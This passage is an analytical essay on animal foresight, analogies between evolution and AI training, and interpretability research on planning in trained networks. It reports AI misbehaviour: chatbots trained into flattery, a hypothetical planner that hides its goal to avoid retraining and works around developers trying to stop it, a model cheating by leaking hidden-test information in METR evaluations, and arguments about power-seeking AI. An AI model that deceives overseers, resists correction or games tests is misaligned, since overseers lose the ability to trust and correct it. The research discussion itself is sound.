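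Suppose a salmon swims upstream when it smells the odour it has learned, and drops back when it loses the odour until it finds it again. A salmon following this rule would pass the wrong tributaries, enter its own and correct its mistakes, all without information about where its stream is or what the stream is for. The memory would do nothing out at sea, so it would let the salmon recognise its stream but would not make it set out to find it.

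The Lake Michigan experiment, in which a scent drew salmon into a stream where they had not grown up, fits this account and the view that salmon store a place equally well. Someone who knows a friend's house only by its red door will go to the wrong house if a neighbour paints another door red, even though she is trying to reach her friend. On Millikan's theory, the scented stream made the salmon's memory misrepresent where home was, as a bar magnet can mislead the bacteria in her example.

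Salmon behaviour is more informative when the fish are not smelling their home river. *Genomic, morphological and migratory patterns in recovering Atlantic salmon populations* (2026) reports that about 91% of tagged adults in a group of English rivers, all but one fish, went to the river their genes indicated they came from. Three of them explored first, including one that entered the Wharfe and the Ure before spawning in the Swale.

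If only the home odour made salmon swim upstream, this fish would have had no reason to enter the Wharfe. Its detour looks like a search, and to search, the fish needs some standard for telling whether it has found what it is looking for. But the fish would follow the same track if it had a general urge to swim up rivers in the spawning season and a rule for leaving those without the right odour.

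The magnetic memory is a better candidate for a stored destination than the odour memory, because it would be useful while the fish is still far away. A salmon could compare the local field with the remembered one, tell whether it was too far north or south, and reduce the difference. The remembered field would then work like a set point for body weight, except that it would regulate position and the fish would have learned its value. But the two memories need not be connected. The salmon could follow the magnetic memory until it smelled the river and then follow the odour memory, without any state that represents the stream where it will spawn.

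A devaluation test could look for such a state. Suppose silt has buried the gravel in a salmon's home stream, so that eggs laid there would die. As with Adams and Dickinson's rats, the salmon would have to learn about the damage without performing the behaviour being tested, so the experimenters would have to show it the ruined gravel without letting it swim there. They would also have to block its sense of smell, or the home odour might lose its attraction by association with silt. But a salmon that can't smell may not recognise the ruined stream as its own. If it doesn't, there is little reason to think that it represents the stream as anything more than the source of an odour.

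## Whether AI training repeats what evolution did

Many writers have compared AI training with evolution, partly to explain how a trained system can act for a distant payoff and partly to predict what goals such systems will have. AI developers know what they rewarded and can rerun a model's training, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of salmon to find out what selection built into them.

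### What corresponds to what

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training algorithm changes the parameters again and again so that the network's outputs score better. The usual comparison is:

| Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm, usually a form of *gradient descent* |
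| Fitness | Reward, or a low *loss* (a measure of error) |
| An organism | A trained model |

Gradient descent calculates, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would improve the score, and moves the parameter that way. Natural selection calculates nothing, but it can have a similar effect. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under certain assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. The squirrel model shows how. With *p* again as the share of hoarders, the average chance of surviving the year is *W* = 0.57*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*), and some algebra turns the rule for the next generation into

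*p′* − *p* = 0.17 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *W*.

The 0.17 is the slope of *W*, or how much average survival rises as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The rest acts as a step size, which depends mainly on how mixed the population is and is zero when all the squirrels are alike. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a step size. But developers choose that step size, and the algorithm computes the slope without relying on deaths.

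People who compare AI training to evolution often conflate two claims. The first is that training can produce far-sighted behaviour in a model that has no represented goal. The second is that when a model does acquire goals, they may differ from what its developers trained it for. A squirrel storing food in its first autumn illustrates the first claim, because its behaviour is far-sighted but probably needs no goal. Illustrating the second requires an animal that clearly has goals, and writers usually choose humans.

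### Storing food at a discount

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It trains a *policy*, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. Developers usually make later rewards count for less by setting a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

Suppose a simulated animal can store food when the days are short. Storing costs 1 point now and pays 10 points ten steps later, in winter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payoff is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.49, so storing is worth 2.49 after its cost. Doing nothing is worth 0, so training favours storing. Other discount factors give other results:

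| Discount factor | Present worth of the payoff | Worth of storing after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.04 | 8.04 |
| 0.95 | 5.99 | 4.99 |
| 0.9 | 3.49 | 2.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

The two sides balance when 10*γ*¹⁰ = 1, where *γ* is the discount factor, so *γ* is about 0.79. Below that value, training favours leaving the food alone.

A simple training rule known as REINFORCE shows what becomes of the 2.49. After the animal stores food, the algorithm changes the parameters *θ* by

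Δ*θ* = *α* × *G* × ∇ log *π*(store | short days).

Here *π* is the policy's probability of storing when the days are short, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. *G* is the discounted total of the rewards, here 2.49, and *α* is the step size. The reward therefore determines how far the parameters move. It need not leave any trace in the policy except a stronger tendency to store.

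The finished policy may contain only the rule "if the days are short, store". Training with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 can produce this same policy, so an engineer could not tell from the policy alone which number the developers had used. Some methods also train a second network to predict future reward, but the policy can run without it after training.

Now suppose the developers freeze the policy's parameters, then remove winter but keep the short days. The policy still stores, so it loses 1 point each time and gains nothing. An agent that plans with a correct model of its world would predict that storing now only loses points, and would stop. A planner whose model still included winter would keep storing, so continued storing does not by itself prove that an agent isn't planning.

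If training continued without winter, *G* would be −1 and each update would make the policy store less often. A policy still in training therefore resembles the squirrel population, which slowly loses its hoarders in mild winters, while a frozen policy resembles a single squirrel.

### Rules, searches and the wrong goal

The example shows that training can produce far-sighted behaviour without a represented goal, but not that it always does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues described two ways a trained network might perform a task. It might use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that work in the situations that came up in training. Or it might *search*, considering possible actions or plans and picking the one that does best by an objective the network itself represents. They expected varied tasks to favour search, because a separate rule for every situation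 would take up too much room in the network. The paper was theoretical, and researchers have since begun to look inside trained networks for evidence of both heuristics and search.

A network that searches has an objective of its own, and the objective can be the wrong one. In the simulated animal's training, a full store and a meal in winter always went together. Training could therefore have produced a planner that aims to eat in winter or a planner that aims to have stored food, and both would have earned the same reward. They come apart only when something changes:

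| What training produced | Winter stops coming, and the agent can tell | Winter still comes, but something blocks the usual store |
|---|---|---|
| A rule: if the days are short, take food to the store | Carries on storing | Keeps going to the blocked store |
| A planner that aims to eat in winter | Stops storing | Finds another place |
| A planner that aims to have stored food | Carries on storing | Finds another place |

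Blocking the store distinguishes the simple rule from the planner with the wrong goal, whereas taking winter away does not. The rule wastes food but fails when it meets an obstacle, while the planner would look for a way round, even if the obstacle was a developer trying to make it stop. This difference shows why mismatched goals worry people more than leftover habits.

### The squirrel as a warning

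In 2007 Yudkowsky used an animal eating sugar in autumn to contrast DNA with brains, and he has since used the squirrel to warn about AI. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that squirrels hoard as instinctively as people scratch an itch, and plausibly don't know that hoarding leads to food later. Its explanation is similar to his earlier one, that the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before they had brains that could plan for winter.

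Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, like evolution, takes whatever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful right away. For example, training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and they think this gave the chatbots something like a basic urge to flatter, which continues even when the user is at risk of psychosis. They add that the training data is ambiguous, since a chatbot would have earned much the same reward for being helpful as for getting people to say it was helpful.

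From this, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent AI would probably pass through a squirrel-like stage, inherit a mess of mistargeted drives, and pursue ends that would kill everyone as a side effect. The squirrel example supports only the first part of this, since an AI's urge to flatter could, like the squirrel's urge, be a rule with no goal behind it. For the step from urges to the goals of a capable planner, they rely on the example of people, who now understand nutrition and still crave sugar. But they concede in a footnote that people sometimes refuse sugar because of what they know. It is therefore an open question how many of these drives would survive in a mind that can reflect on them, and the squirrel example doesn't help answer it.

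### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the human example. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues mainly against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI safe, but his reasons also apply to goals. Human evolution had two levels of learning, one in the genes and one in the brain. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and then selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Genes set up the learning process, but the brain learns what to value from its own rewards and experience, and selection doesn't correct it when it learns the wrong thing. In AI training, developers adjust the network itself at every step.

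Pope also thinks ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, because someone born today learns in today's world from the start. A difference between them therefore doesn't show how a finished system behaves when its surroundings change. In Pope's view, people misdescribe the change from ancestral to modern life when they treat it as though evolution had trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another.

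Pope's argument is a strong objection to using humans as the example, but a weak one to using squirrels. Squirrels don't have to learn the urge to bury nuts, so one that hoards in a cage with plenty of food is acting on an urge that natural selection fixed over past winters, much as the frozen policy does. The argument therefore weakens the claim that training can produce far-sighted behaviour without a goal only a little, and the claim about mismatched goals much more.

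In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, imagines a history in which human abilities grew gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He thinks it would be crazy not to find that history reassuring about AI, so our actual history must count as some evidence for concern. He adds that it is hardly comforting if a person's goals depend almost entirely on what the brain happens to learn from, because developers keep training new systems on new data with new methods. Pope replied in a comment on the post that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him.

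Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides some evidence, but Pope's explanation affects how strong it is. If genes that only set up a learning process were always likely to produce people with other goals, the existence of such people is weak evidence about networks that developers adjust directly. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a compromise from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. On this version, the comparison gets closer the longer developers let a system learn without checking it.

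### Whether fitness was ever a target

Other critics say that evolution had no goal, so humans cannot have failed to meet it. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and which traits it favours can change. When soot blackened English trees, birds overlooked dark peppered moths, so selection favoured dark wings until the air became cleaner, when it favoured light wings again. Fitter moths spread both times, but no single feature of moths was the goal throughout.

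In the squirrel model, the relative fitness of 1.425 measures the advantage of burying nuts. Selection favoured this behaviour, and squirrels still do it. By analogy, a model that developers consistently trained to be honest should stay honest too. Developers can also keep their standard constant throughout training, whereas selection pressures shift as the climate changes.

Defenders of the analogy can best reply by accepting nearly all of this. They need only claim that a model will not necessarily have the goal of maximising the reward it was trained on. A participant in the forum thread *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes this claim without mentioning evolution, and adds that the model may not even know what the reward is. The REINFORCE formula supports the claim, since the reward only scales the update.

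The fact that a model keeps the traits training favoured is also less reassuring when those traits are abstract. A squirrel buries a nut with movements so specific that they look the same in a forest and on a cage floor. Curiosity, by contrast, can lead to many different actions. It may once have led people to try unfamiliar plants, and it has since led them to build space telescopes, a behaviour that selection had never acted on. A model with a similarly open-ended goal could keep that goal and still do things no one saw in training. The critics' optimism is therefore better founded for models that follow rules than for models that plan.

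### Evidence from AI itself

Twenty years ago researchers had few capable AI systems to study, so an analogy was a reasonable place to start. Now they can train a network, change its surroundings and watch what it does, and many critics think this evidence should replace the comparison with evolution. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character who expects disaster promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution. A sceptical character had hoped for research on AI, such as papers on the *inductive biases* of gradient descent, meaning which of several equally successful solutions it tends to find.

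That is the right thing to ask about in the case of horizons, because the storing rule and both planners earn the same reward. A developer can't learn from squirrels which of the three gradient descent will find.

A contributor to the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* agrees that enough detail about deep learning would make the analogy between evolution and AI training unnecessary, but doubts that researchers have enough yet. On this account, the analogy only had to show that selecting hard for success at something doesn't necessarily produce a thing that wants it. One real case is enough to show this, whatever researchers later learn about AI. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and confident predictions of disaster depend on that frequency.

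Direct evidence from AI models is also limited. Mowshowitz points out that pessimists expect today's safety methods to fail once models become more capable, so the success of those methods on today's models is only weak evidence against the pessimists' view. That is fair, and it leaves less evidence about more capable models, but it doesn't make evolution a better guide to them.

### Breeders and blind selection

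Selection can also act between AI systems, when companies copy and build on some models and drop others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this will favour selfish, power-seeking AI. He relied on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selfishness is common in nature because blind selection favours it, but breeders can select for the opposite. Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition needn't change this, citing airlines, which competed for passengers who cared about safety and became safer. They don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since people also breed fighting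 dogs, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, applies a similar idea to the training of a single model. Selective breeding seems a better comparison than wild evolution because, in both breeding and training, somebody decides what to reward.

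The main difficulty is that an AI system might understand what its developers are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the objection is circular. But a goal and some foresight would be enough, without any wish to survive for its own sake. A planner that aimed to have stored food could hide that aim because developers who noticed it would retrain the planner, and less food would then be stored. Boudry and Friederich know of the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, but they set it aside to concentrate on natural selection.

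Breeders also can't see everything they select. Darwin wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that plant breeders working without genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and that the inside of a neural network is similarly hard to see. They argue that this doesn't make the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. Even so, a developer who rewards storing sees only that the model stores, not whether it follows a rule or a plan.

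### Differences that affect the horizon

The timing of feedback matters a great deal to how far ahead a model looks. Selection acts on how a whole life turns out, so a squirrel's hoarding spreads only if the squirrel survives the winter, whereas a developer can reward a single action as soon as it happens. The disagreements over whether fitness is a target and whether human abilities grew suddenly have little bearing on this.

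Suppose the developer gives the simulated animal 2 points every time it stores food. After the 1-point penalty for storing, the animal gains 1 point immediately, so training favours storing even with a discount factor of 0, at which the later meal counts for nothing. The animal still prepares for winter, although neither the policy nor the training algorithm accounts for it. Only the developer looked ahead to winter, and nobody did that in the evolution of squirrels.

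Foresight also lets developers correct a policy before it fails. Yudkowsky has often used people's love of ice cream as an example of a desire that no longer serves its evolutionary purpose. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that evolution could not select against the desire for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment. Developers, however, can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want.

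In the storing example, a developer who expected some mild winters could include them in training. If the animal couldn't tell which kind was coming, storing would still be worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.9 as long as fewer than about 71% of winters were mild, since 0.29 × 3.49 is about 1. With a weather forecast, the animal could learn to store only when the forecast was bad. It would then stop storing if someone cancelled winter and the forecast reflected the change. This would look like foresight, but the animal could still be following a rule with two cues instead of one, and the rule would cover only the changes the developer had thought of.

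The squirrel is an even poorer guide to AI systems trained on text. Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people who plan, and who explain why they save for old age or stock up before a storm. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, that current AI systems learn by imitating human text and solving synthetic challenges, which is nothing like the life of a hunter-gatherer. But this difference also weakens their squirrel argument, which depends on squirrels needing an urge to hoard before any of them could have understood winter. A language model usually has a good deal of information about winter, and about why people prepare for it, before anyone rewards it for acting.

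Gradient descent may therefore easily produce a goal such as "have food in winter", although selection on early squirrels could not. That makes represented goals more likely in language models than the comparison with squirrels suggests, and it gives developers a better chance of training the goal they intended. It doesn't settle which goal they get, because the training text also describes people who hoard for the sake of hoarding and people who flatter to get what they want. It also doesn't show that a model uses what it has learned about winter when it acts, since a model could explain why squirrels store nuts and still store food by following a rule triggered by short days.

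## Tests for plans and goals inside trained networks

To learn how cicadas count years, Karban and his colleagues had to make trees leaf twice in one year. A trained network is much easier to examine. Researchers can record every number inside it while it runs, change any of those numbers, and run it again from the same starting point. If the network stores a plan, they should be able to find it, replace it with another, and watch the network carry out the new one.

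### Why reading a state is not enough

To look for a plan, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that reads one piece of information out of a network's activations, which are the values its units take as it runs. The simplest probes are linear. For each possible answer *k*, the probe multiplies the activations *g* by a list of weights *w*ₖ and adds up the results:

score for *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

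The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. Researchers set its weights using examples with known answers, then test it on new ones.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The food-storing policy, for example, responds only to day length. A probe could still predict winter ten steps ahead with perfect accuracy by detecting "short days" in the policy's activations.

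In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. Activations can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that later parts of the network never use (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations belonging to the objects, but swapping in activations from another run did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many features a probe relies on have little effect on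 the model's behaviour. Deleting features used by both the probe and the model changed the model's output substantially more than deleting an equal number used only by the probe.

A better test is to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match, much as researchers did with the voltage patterns in flatworms.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

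Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its training was *model-free*, meaning it was given no model of how the game works and no procedure for searching through moves. It still behaves like a planner, and it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. This behaviour does not establish that the agent plans, because Lind's simulated ravens also seemed to plan although they only learned the values of things.

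Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan might consist of. For each square of the grid, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. They could fill in the answers only after the agent had finished the level, because the answers depend on its later moves. Linear probes predicted these answers from the agent's activations far better than similar probes that received only the board. The probes were therefore picking up information the agent had computed, rather than computing it themselves from the board.

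Bush and colleagues then watched the plans form by drawing the decoded moves as arrows on the board. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a shorter route turned out to be blocked, they shifted to a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps, during which its network ran 15 times. The decoded plan then predicted the agent's later moves more accurately, although the board had not changed. If the network were only producing a fixed response to the board, the extra runs would not have improved the plan.

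Finally, they altered the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. To change its mind, they added the probe's own weights to its activations:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

On squares along the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction they wanted. The attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size, using 200 levels for each kind of route:

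| Route they tried to change | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some sets of random weights worked much better than others, so the averages in the last column are rough. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random weights hardly ever worked. The agent's training history also fits these results. Over its first 50 million moves, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time only once probes could read its plans reliably.

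### The channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed an agent of the same design and were able to read its plans without probes. The agent's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected all 96 and classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold parts of future routes. If a channel for pushing boxes down is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box down when one is on that square.

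Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. The agent needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel then stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

The agent builds its plan from short fragments, which appear next to the boxes and targets as soon as it sees the board. Small grids of learned weights, called kernels, extend each fragment one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels that turn a path are weaker than those that extend it straight, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels pass these back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

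To test whether the agent needs these stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step, but let them keep responding to the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

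They also tried to make the agent choose a different move, using 10,000 recorded moves. Changing the channels for boxes worked 86.3% of the time, compared with the 82.5% they report for probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They attribute these differences to the probes relying partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

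These states count as representations under the definition used for animals, since they stand for future moves and guide the agent accordingly. But the experiments changed the agent's route, not the value of reaching a target, so they are better evidence of a represented plan than of a represented goal. The agent can also see the target from the first move, whereas a squirrel storing food in September can't perceive the winter when it will eat that food.

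Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels also work as a measure of value, and that the agent is a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues predicted, a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. That objective differs slightly from the one used in training. Every move cost the agent 0.1 points in training, but the activations do not weaken as a path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the fragments of a short path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

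A free-floating rationale can partly explain sensible behaviour even in an agent that plans. The agent's training favoured short routes because each move was penalised, but nothing in the path channels seems to represent the penalty.

### Foragers without a world model

A forager has to deal with more uncertainty than a Sokoban player, because it can't see most of its surroundings. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in an arena of 96 by 96 squares while seeing only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agents had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. After they ate the food in a patch, it took a while to return. The agents had no explicit model of the world, and they were rewarded for keeping health, food, drink and energy above half.

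In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows, their food. People usually credit this kind of behaviour to planning. It needs memory, since agents whose networks had none did much worse.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used linear decoders to predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its current activations, and did better than chance. They interpret this as evidence of planning, but it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results because it comes from reading the activations rather than changing them. An agent near the edge of the arena, for example, can only move along it or inwards, so its current position helps predict its later one even if it has no plan.

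Besides being rewarded for survival, the agents were also trained to report their position relative to where they had started. Without this extra task, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Reward for survival alone evidently did not produce the decodable information about position that the claim about planning depends on.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that predicting the world improves foraging. Their agents earned 30 × e^(−0.01*n*) points on the *n*th step in a patch and nothing while travelling. To earn the most, a forager should leave a patch when the reward per step falls to the forager's overall average, counting travel. If patches are 20 steps apart, this happens after about 57 steps, when the reward has fallen to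 about 17 points. An agent that learned a model of its surroundings also learned to leave at close to the best times, and Fonseca and colleagues contrast it with two model-free agents.

But a forager could do equally well without predicting anything, by remembering its average intake and leaving when its current intake drops to that level. Its good timing is therefore no better evidence of foresight than a cicada's.

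### Planning and improvising in language models

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It might choose each token only when it reaches that point in the text, or it might choose a later token in advance and write towards it. The finished text can be the same either way, just as an undisturbed bird flies the same route whether it is following a fixed heading or navigating to a destination.

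Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a model as planning only if one of its internal features passes two tests:

- The feature promotes a token that the model will write later.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one of those in between, and the later token disappears from the text.

If suppressing the feature makes a difference only immediately before the later token, the case counts as improvisation under this test. The case remains undecided if that token was already in the prompt or if the suppression produces nonsense.

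One of their examples is a rhyme for the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, plans its answer. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. That line normally ended with "a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended it with "a powerful habit".

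Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, solved the same task in a different way. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that passed both tests. The features for "habit" began to matter only at the last word, where cues about sound and about compulsion seem to have combined.

The small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the 1. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. Across 60 tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. An earlier version, not yet trained to follow instructions, also planned, but less successfully.

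Larger models may plan more, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues, but probes can exaggerate how much. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read a coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and this ability emerged with size. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which changing the activations at the line break showed that the model was using them there. Other models may keep a plan somewhere else, such as at the last word of the first line. They may also have no plan, since information about what comes later can be present just because it helps with the current token. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility for events in stories.

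### A language model in a grid world

Rhymes and brackets lie only a few tokens ahead, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on a goal that it could reach only by a series of actions. The researchers described a grid in text to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

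The model chose good moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. But mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the problem rather than to familiar layouts.

In one version, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model largely passed this test, which is close to a devaluation test, picking up the key in only 17% of runs.

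The key still had some influence on the model's moves. In the version without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key. Scrub-jays' behaviour is similarly mixed, since they choose sensibly where to store food but also cache stones.

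Probes decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans of several moves. After the model reasoned in words about its next move, the activations contained more about that move and less about the layout and later moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map. A wrong turn can therefore come from a mistaken map even when the model's moves are still directed at the goal.

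These probes were non-linear, which makes their results harder to interpret. A more powerful probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To show that the model uses its map to choose its moves, researchers would have to move the goal on the map but not in the text and see which way the model went.

### What METR's time horizon measures

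In discussions of AI progress, "horizon" often has a different meaning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then lets a model try them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR gets this from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

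chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is how long a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

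METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty. A model with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily look 16 hours ahead, or even work for 16 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. A model could get through such a task by dealing with each problem as it appears, as a salmon can get home by sniffing at each fork. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's terms, it could be considering only one step ahead, however long the task is.

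METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same kind of set-up. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about hidden tests. Scoring such a run as a success or a failure changes the horizon, but not what the model represented during the run. This cheating is better evidence of looking ahead than the horizon is, because the model acted early to get information it could use later. Even so, a learned habit of attacking test systems could produce the same behaviour.

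How well the horizon measures performance is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice than METR's trend suggests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

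### Plans written in words

Many agents built on language models write out a plan before they act, so researchers can compare the plan with the agent's actions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan, then worked with that plan in its instructions, choosing one action at a time in response to what had just happened. A program checked whether the model carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

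| Tasks | Plans kept, all lengths | Plans of 4–5 steps kept | Plans of 8–10 steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

The ranges cover the three models. Some decline with length is unsurprising, because a longer plan gives a model more chances to depart from it. If each step had the same independent chance of being kept, doubling a plan's length would square the chance of keeping the whole plan. Models that kept a third of their short plans would then keep about a ninth of their long ones, which is roughly what happened on Mind2Web. On ALFWorld, the models kept hardly any long plans, although some of those figures come from few cases.

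On ALFWorld, departing from the plan seems to have lowered the success rate, although a departure can be sensible, for example when an agent discovers that a step is unnecessary. When Oota and colleagues used separate programs to run each type of plan in its intended way, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. Part of this improvement may come from other things the programs do, since one of them tries several plans and picks the best result. And because the programs enforce the plan from outside the network, the improvement doesn't show that the network had become better at maintaining a distant goal.

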